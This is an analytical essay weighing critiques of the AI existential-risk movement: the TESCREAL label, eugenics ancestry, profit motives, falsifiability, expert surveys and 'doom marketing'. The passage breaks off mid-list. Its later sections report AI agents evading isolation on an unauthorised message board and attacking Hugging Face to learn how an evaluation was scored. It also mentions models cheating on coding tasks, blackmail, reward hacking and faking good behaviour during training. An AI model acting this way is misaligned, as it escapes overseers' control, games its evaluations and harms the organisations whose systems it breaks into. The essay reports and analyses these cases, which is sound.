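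Ozy Brennan concedes more in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan writes that someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would have to start with what Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise those in charge. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly agree that AI will do much to determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, but they disagree about whether to build it now. Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a creed that everyone in the conversation holds. It isn't unusual for an effective altruist to accept the argument about AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

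Torres has drawn finer distinctions elsewhere. Beard and Torres (2024) divide the academic study of existential risk into three schools of thought and describe only the earliest as explicitly transhumanist. Another grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, and the third came from contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, describes the bundle as "distinct but overlapping communities". That seems about right, because the acronym fits the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky reasonably well but fits people less well the further they are from that circle.

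### Descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a project to improve the "human stock". People with desirable traits would have more children, and people whom eugenicists considered unfit would have fewer. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's distinction between this first wave of eugenics and a second, which emerged in the 1990s. By then genetic engineering had made it seem possible to improve people within one generation, rather than over many through selective breeding.

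Transhumanism connects the two waves. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after his essay on transhumanism. Torres thinks eugenicists like Huxley reasoned that if breeding could produce the best possible humans, they might as well go on to produce something better than humans.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old eugenic attitudes survive in the movement. Their strongest example is Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" along with nuclear war and a superintelligence that takes over. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, and that if such selection continued for long enough, humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile".

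This is a classic eugenicist fear, but Bostrom immediately played it down. He pointed out that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that natural selection is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. One such development was genetic engineering that would let parents choose cleverer children, which is what Gebru and Torres mean by the second wave. The passage is good evidence that eugenic ideas were familiar in Bostrom's circle and that people there discussed them without much embarrassment. But it doesn't show that the worry about AI depends on those ideas, since Bostrom could have left the entry out without changing anything he wrote about superintelligence.

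Torres also found a 1996 email in which Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the email. Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. Other leading figures on the list also ranked races by intelligence, according to Globaia, and some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis.

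More recent evidence comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring members of the community. The system deducted points for an IQ below 120 and for work on poverty or climate change, and added points for work on AI safety. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many scholars regard as racist.

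Transhumanists reply that their programme is voluntary. Philosophers call it "liberal eugenics", to contrast it with the authoritarian kind. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. For example, if most parents selected embryos for predicted test scores, other parents might feel they had no real choice, and insurers might start to treat a child's disability as the parents' fault.

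Still, the difference between force and choice weakens the argument. People condemn the eugenics of the 1930s mainly because states sterilised and killed people, and because it ranked human beings by race and supposed quality. A couple who choose an embryo without a fatal disease do neither, so calling both practices eugenics doesn't make them equally bad. The condemnation does apply to anyone who ranks people's worth by race or IQ, even if they would never force anyone to do anything. Critics therefore have to make the charge person by person. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains, with some justice, that the acronym lets critics avoid this and blame everyone it covers for the worst members of the group.

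The lineage matters least to the claim that AI could escape human control. That claim is about how developers train machines, and rejecting it because Huxley was a eugenicist would be the genetic fallacy. Gebru points out that eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible, but she adds that nobody ever says they want to do the most evil possible. This resemblance would therefore implicate almost every reformer in history. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces almost everything the critics say about the bundle to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century, but that history can't refute them either.

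Other scholars have built on the argument that the movement descends from eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of anti-Blackness in AI safety, cites this lineage in arguing that the movement promises to liberate all of humanity while relying on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and marginalised people. This criticism could stand without the link to eugenics, because people can ask who chose the movement's priorities and whose lives got little weight in them regardless of what Galton believed.

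### Philosophy and profit

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are pursuing AI for money, but argues in Truthdig that "the profit motive is only part of the picture". Gebru and Torres also grant that many people who work on AGI don't hold TESCREAL beliefs. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and paid for the early work.

The critics have a good case about how the companies started. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, AGI was a fringe subject, and someone interested only in profit had easier ways to make money. The company's backers included people already interested in the singularity. Legg had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the title of a 2007 book that Goertzel co-edited. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced Musk and Thiel in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, and in 2015 both men helped to launch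 OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because, according to Gebru, OpenAI "wasn't effective altruists enough" for them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both began partly as responses to the danger of an earlier company.

Profit explains the companies' growth much better. Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI in 2023 was $10 billion, over 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, less than one per cent of what it raised by selling shares in November 2026. Investors didn't need a view about posthumans to buy those shares. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and such systems might be profitable to own.

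Gebru's account of Musk is about rivalry and hardly depends on longtermism either. She thinks he has been perfectly consistent, because he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company and then announces a company of his own.

She also combines the two explanations by calling the bundle a "secular religion" that suits billionaires, because it lets them believe they are important enough to save humanity without having to stop being billionaires or give their money to people alive now. This could explain why rich people fund some ideas and neglect others. But effective altruism began with global poverty, and its largest funder still supports that work alongside AI safety, so funders can't be as selective as she suggests.

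The wish to build a thinking machine is also older than the bundle. The 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field, written two years before Huxley's essay, already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service in 2026 that the TESCREAL account "is highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the historical point. Gebru gave a better answer in 2023, when she said that writers had found eugenicist undertones in the field as far back as John McCarthy, one of the people who named it. If so, the undertones didn't come from the seven ideologies, most of which didn't exist yet.

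In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres describes the argument as the claim that the AGI race "emerged out of" the movement, which has roots in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism. This claim about origins is easier to defend than the claim that the movement's ideals still drive the race, because a company can stay in the race for reasons its founders never had.

### Doom and utopia

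Torres argues that those who fear AGI and those who want to hurry it along imagine much the same paradise, in which people live for ever, become digital and colonise space. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru calls the two outlooks "two sides of the same coin". In both, an enlightened few must save humanity, either by building the machine that will rescue it or by guarding against the machine that would destroy it. *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of an apocalypse has made these people want to build AGI first, rather than stop pursuing it. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this well, and so does Jacob Coxon's complaint that the two companies are racing.

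But people who share a vision of the future can want opposite laws. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, observes that longtermism can either motivate criticism of AI on grounds of existential risk or justify AGI as something humanity's future requires. Longtermism alone therefore doesn't explain why anyone races to build AGI. We also need to know how dangerous they think AGI is and what they stand to gain. Brennan similarly thinks Torres's quarrel with longtermists is really about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might drive us extinct in thirty years.

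Gebru and Torres have since extended the label to national politics, saying that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency support TESCREAL ideals, especially because of his close work with Musk. But his administration has campaigned against effective altruism, the "EA" in the acronym. The label may still describe a hope about technology that the administration and effective altruists share, but it won't help predict their policies.

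Torres has a more serious worry about the utopia itself. Torres was once a longtermist, and left partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Many of them had combined a vision of paradise with a willingness to judge every act by its consequences. Longtermist arithmetic can look like that. Bostrom once supposed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives, and considered an action that lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. The expected gain is

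0.01 × 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives,

which exceeds the number of people now alive by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>. (Bostrom's own wording gives a smaller figure, though it is still enormous.) If such sums settled what to do, they could justify almost any crime. Torres cites Yudkowsky, who has endorsed military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war.

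Brennan has several replies. Repugnant thought experiments are common in academic ethics, and philosophers seldom act on them. Effective altruists treat conclusions like Bostrom's as paradoxes, and talk about "getting off the crazy train" before they reach them. Most people who work on AI risk think the danger is large and near, so their case doesn't depend on a probability like 10<sup>-20</sup>. Yudkowsky proposed the strikes as a way to enforce an international treaty, and governments have weighed such risks since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it without threatening force.

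These replies answer much of the charge, but they rely on people having the good sense to ignore an argument they can't refute. Brennan admits that effective altruists struggle to give a principled account of where they stop following such arguments. Bankman-Fried, who set out to get rich so that he could give the money away, committed an enormous fraud. Effective altruists condemned it, but Torres is right that a belief in astronomical stakes can make ordinary rules seem unimportant. On policy, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, which is odd if the two men represent one ideology and Torres is its chief opponent.

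### Systems with no defined purpose

The claim about testing starts from ordinary engineering practice, which is to test a product on the job it has to do, in the conditions where it will do it. AGI has no agreed job. Besides OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work, Globaia quotes one that requires the abilities of "a smart, well-educated human" and another that calls for an algorithm able to learn and act "in any environment". Nobody can list every task and condition for such a system, so nobody can design tests that would show it to be safe.

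Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including antisemitism and crushed glass. A general system also needs so much training data that its builders are unlikely to know what the data contain. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers used to train popular image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

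None of this depends on Galton or Huxley. Galactica would be just as hard to test if transhumanism had nothing to do with eugenics, and a reliable test for general systems would work whatever the engineers who found it thought about IQ. Blili-Hamelin et al., in *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, reach a similar recommendation by another route. They urge researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and to set more specific ones. They list six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, none of which concerns the movement's ancestry. These include an illusion that everyone agrees on the aim and a presumption that the aim is free of values.

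The argument also has weaknesses. A safety test need not cover every use of a model, just as a driving test does not cover every road. Evaluators can check a general model for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon, without listing everything else it might do. A company can also put the model inside a narrow product and test the product. Gebru and Torres can answer that such checks find only the dangers somebody thought to look for. For example, a list of intended uses for OpenAI's agents is unlikely to have included their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

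Gebru and Torres agree with the safety researchers they criticise that developers can't reliably check what training has put into a model, but they disagree about the remedy. Many safety researchers want better tests and enough time to invent them. Gebru and Torres want companies to build small systems for well-defined tasks, like those of Lesan AI, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer has said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, even though the big models performed poorly in those languages. In cases like this, little seems to be lost by choosing a small system, but much more would be lost in fields where a general model does the job better than any narrow one.

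## Whether the movement's beliefs respond to evidence

A belief responds to evidence if some observations would count against it and the people who hold it become less confident when those observations arrive. Critics say the existential-risk movement fails this test, and they often use "unfalsifiable" for several different faults.

A claim is unfalsifiable when no possible observation could count against it. The claim that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 is falsifiable, because it would be proved wrong if people were still alive in 2031. If the claim is only that AI will kill everyone eventually, no amount of waiting can disprove it, because the disaster could still be ahead.

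A belief is self-sealing when the people who hold it have an explanation ready for any evidence against it. Someone might take an AI's bad behaviour as proof that it is dangerous, and its good behaviour as proof that it has learned to hide its aims. The fault lies in how people defend the claim, and they can defend even a testable claim this way.

In an insular community, where members get their information, jobs and esteem mostly from one another, shared mistakes are likely to survive. But the community's beliefs can still be testable, or even true.

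The fact that AI has never wiped out humanity does not establish any of these faults. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no past cases to study, but they used physics that had been tested in other ways to calculate how quickly burning air would lose heat, and concluded that the fire would go out. The question about AI is harder because nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how advanced AI will behave. The lack of such a theory is a reason for uncertainty, and it does not support a very low estimate of the risk any more than a very high one.

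Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far an observation should move someone:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

Suppose a worried researcher starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a decade without serious incidents had a 70% chance if the danger is real and a 95% chance if it isn't. After such a decade her odds are 1/9 × 0.70/0.95, or about 0.08, which is a probability of just under 8%. She has responded correctly to reassuring evidence and has barely changed her mind. Her belief is unfalsifiable only if she thinks everything she could observe is equally likely either way, because then the ratio of the two chances is always 1.

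### A theory without early tests

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the charge of unfalsifiability at greatest length. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the same year. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded and run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and they mention that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They would lose a good deal if governments took the book's advice.

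Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody chose and that hardly resemble human ones. They argue that once the AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but unpredictably gave them a taste for ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They want a theory that has passed some test on weaker systems, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. The chapter with the book's main argument instead contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about a made-up company. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behavior by today's models is weak evidence, because companies train the models to sound friendly. The essay compares this reasoning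 to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with the plot, but the plot is implausible without other evidence.

The book's online appendix does list some evidence, including models that cheated on coding tasks and one that resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is human rather than alien. This fairly answers the word "alien", but it has the same fault they find in the book. People have done almost everything, including genocide, so hardly anything an AI did could count against a theory that it has "human drives". One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader reposted the essay, called the issue a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous enough.

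The essay's arguments about mechanism are more useful, because engineers can investigate them. Evolution could alter only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to how children learn. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

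Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that any safety method has to be developed on an AI too weak to kill everyone and then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long range in between. They give Microsoft as an example of something in that range, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect that faults in AI systems in that range would show up while people could still correct them.

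Another commenter replied that some dangers can't appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way to fake good behaviour during training, a future AI might think of it too, even if no present model can. The commenter is right that an argument can be a good reason to worry before any experiment confirms it. But this argument shows only that the danger is possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book's title that everyone will die. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a stronger objection to their claim than to a 10% estimate of the risk.

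Barnett and colleagues end by likening the book's method to theology, since both involve long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blogs many rationalists read, had answered a similar comparison in 2018. His Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* gives a mock proof that physicists invented black holes in their own image, as stars that suck up everyone else's resources. Anyone who looks for resemblances of this kind will find them. This reply does not address the complaint that nobody can test the book's theory.

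### Odds, dates and track records

Alexander's own estimates came under attack in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September he challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and he stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are "preposterous".

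Pinker has long objected to how the movement reasons. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused it of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the disaster is only 33%. At 50% a step, it is 3%. But this applies only if every step is necessary. If AI could cause extinction in several ways, ruling out one leaves the rest. Gowers discusses a paper in which Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to classify those ways.

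Past warnings are another source of evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) observes that people have often expected technology to destroy civilisation and that it hasn't yet. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but it can't settle the matter, because a true warning of extinction would also come after an unbroken run of false ones. The article accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

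In November, Pinker turned to a forecast with dates. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the more frightening ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In this ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030 because they are in its way. Pinker points out that Alexander and his co-authors called 2027 their most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. That year was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and the killing comes about three years later. He adds that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

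*AI 2027* is falsifiable. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and moved his forecast to around 2030. Sympathetic readers will call this honest updating, while sceptics will compare it to preachers postponing the end of the world. To tell who is right, we'd have to see whether repeated delays also make forecasters less confident in the theory behind the dates.

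Alexander's odds of extinction are harder to test than the dates, since someone who gives a one-in-four chance of extinction already expects humanity to survive. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Several writers had already said much the same about Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. Shendruk complained that the number sounded scientific but had no data behind it (2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Gold added that the public will mistake it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events (2026, *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*).

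*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of existential risk from AI that differ by a factor of about ten thousand, from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such numbers are still better than saying that AI "might" kill everyone, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could both agree with that. Numbers also let other people see when someone changes their mind.

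Nobody could collect winnings after extinction, but a bet can still make such beliefs more costly to hold if the skeptic pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies to Pinker mainly by examining Pinker's own predictions. Alexander recalls a 2022 debate about why GPT-3 couldn't count trophies on a table. Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't manage it either, but GPT-4 did, as Alexander had predicted. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By the time of the letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

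Pinker's scepticism rests on a theory of intelligence. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He notes that models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

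Alexander predicted how capable AI would become better than Pinker did, so Pinker should probably trust his theory less. But they were arguing about capability, which is only one part of the argument that AI could cause extinction. Neither man has a comparable record on whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

### The research culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community rather than its predictions. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the same issue of First Monday as "The TESCREAL Bundle". They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a network whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

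The paper examines four activities through which the community recruits people and produces research: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from a career service, win a prize from a donor who already shares the worry, and then write posts that persuade the next student. Each step is reasonable, but the student could go from first interest to a full-time career without having to answer a well-informed opponent.

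Defenders can reply that this describes most young fields. AI ethics researchers also train one another and judge one another's papers. How the community treats people who disagree matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Carla Cremer, the former effective altruist, and Luke Kemp reported in 2021 that some colleagues had urged them not to publish a critique of the field, partly for fear of offending its funders. But Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI risk, although it also judged the essays. The Mechanize essay reached the Effective Altruism Forum because one of the forum's own users liked it.

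An insular community should also tend towards agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk above 95% and that of Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher, at 46%. They disagree greatly about what will happen but much less about what to work on, because both figures are high enough to justify a career in AI safety. If the community has a shared blind spot, it probably concerns whether the risk is serious at all.

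### What people had observed by the end of 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, breaks the argument for extinction into three links: an AI that keeps improving itself, an AI with strategic awareness of its own, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed any of them.

The paper's result for the claim about lethal misalignment could hardly have been different, because no one would survive an extinction to report it. The other two links are fairer tests.

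El Louadi reported that improvement in self-improvement experiments had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025. He also found no sudden change in the rate of progress. As evidence of diminishing returns, he showed that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. The MMLU figures are weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

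In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI data on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, let alone that AI now improves itself without people. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, and that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). So El Louadi's statement about smooth progress is out of date, but his statement that nobody has seen sustained, autonomous self-improvement still seems to be true.

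Some researchers expect that to change quickly. DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other scholars warned in September 2026 that AI research done by AI might compress a year of progress into five weeks. This forecast could turn out to be wrong.

The evidence on strategic behaviour changed more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

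The agents acted on the fact that someone was scoring them, and hundreds of them worked together without instructions, which counts against the view that current systems lack strategic awareness. Their behavior also supports two premises of the argument that AI could cause extinction: that training can produce aims developers didn't intend, and that developers can't yet contain their systems reliably.

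The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that the agents were trying to hurt people, although Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI could cause extinction without trying to hurt anyone. The evaluation was about hacking, so the attack was fairly close to the work OpenAI had given the agents. People also discovered the attack and could study it afterwards. Breaking into a company's computers falls far short of defeating every attempt to stop a system that threatens eight billion people.

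METR is independent of OpenAI but less independent of the movement, since it began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded. A sceptic might therefore discount its interpretation of the agents' motives. The attack itself is harder to discount, because OpenAI has published its own report on it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that agents from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026.

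Sceptics have their own explanation of these events. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argues that an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. Barnett and colleagues had also allowed for something like the Hugging Face attack. They counted reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend, among the most plausible future risks, and expected AI systems to resist control in some circumstances long before they could take over the world.

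The attack therefore does little to decide between Barnett and Yudkowsky, because both accounts made something like it fairly likely. It should have more effect on people who thought AI would remain an obedient tool. Believers and sceptics would learn more from the next incident, or the lack of one, if they said in advance what they expected. Several years of widespread, highly capable agents without another such attack ought to reassure believers, as should a reliable way to check what aims training has produced.

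### Worry outside the movement

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that worry about AI extends well beyond the movement, which makes it harder for critics to debunk the worry by explaining it as a product of the movement's social circle. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found that experts gave about a one-in-three chance that highly capable AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, which includes outcomes well short of extinction.

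The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The figure is a range because AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways.

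Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the movement's perspective. For some, respondents had to suppose that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts.

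Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues disagree with one another more than people think.

The objections about wording and sampling are stronger than the one about money. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and only around 14% took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard were asked a slightly altered version of the question, and their median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. The funding would matter mainly if it had influenced the wording or the sample,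 and critics can examine both directly.

More recent surveys show no sign that the worry is fading. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research prioritised more highly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses these figures to argue that experts without links to the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported another survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

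Surveys like these are good evidence that the concern extends well beyond the movement, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because building AI and predicting its effects on civilisation are different skills. As Dietterich remarked, most respondents probably didn't carry out a careful risk analysis. Asking more respondents won't help if they all draw on the same published opinions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose answers are hardly independent because the models learned from human writing.

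Prominent scientists outside the movement have come to share its worry in different ways. Hinton and Bengio, who both became publicly alarmed in 2023, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for work on the methods behind modern AI. LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, remains unworried. Hinton and Bengio had made their reputations long before they warned of extinction, so a wish for effective altruists' approval is a poor explanation of why they spoke up.

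The mathematicians are a less independent case. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. Gowers, whom he recruited as an adviser, admits that he had long avoided thinking about the danger and relied on objections that informed people had already answered. He found the book by Yudkowsky and Soares better than he had expected. People who change their minds after reading the movement's books aren't a separate source of evidence, but they do show that the arguments can persuade people with no career or friendships at stake.

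The Chinese Communist Party is even further from the Bay Area. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party might welcome a slowdown in American AI development, so its alarm, like Anthropic's, is not proof of the danger on its own. The idea of an intelligence explosion is also older than the movement. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, 35 years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute.

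## The argument that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

I. J. Good and the editors of Qiushi had no chatbot to sell when they gave their warnings, but many of the people whose warnings made headlines in September 2026 did, or worked for companies that did. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Critics concluded that talk of extinction was part of the sales pitch. Their argument is attractive because it explains why well-informed people might have a motive to exaggerate a danger, so critics don't have to suppose that those people are stupid.

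### Criti-hype and doom marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about how academics and journalists criticise new technology. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic believes a company's boast that its product will change everything, adds that the change will be terrible, and so gives the company free publicity. In a podcast notice, Vice jokes that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something", and applies Vinsel's idea to AI, social media and biogenetics.

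Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later piece, from 2024, in which he faults progressive academics for studying whatever emerging technology is most hyped rather than those that already hurt people. A company that warns about its own product is a different case, because the same people both boast and criticise. The journalist Brian Merchant prefers the term "doom marketing". In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) uses it to mean talking about extinction to impress investors, partners, consumers and the state with the power of a product.

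Both terms assume that the claims about AI's power are inflated. That was easier to assume in 2021, before AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. But a company can be right about what its models can do and still exaggerate the chance that they will kill everyone.

### The argument in four steps

1. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning of extinction is also a claim about power.
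2. Claims of power attract investors, customers and talented staff.
3. AI companies know this.
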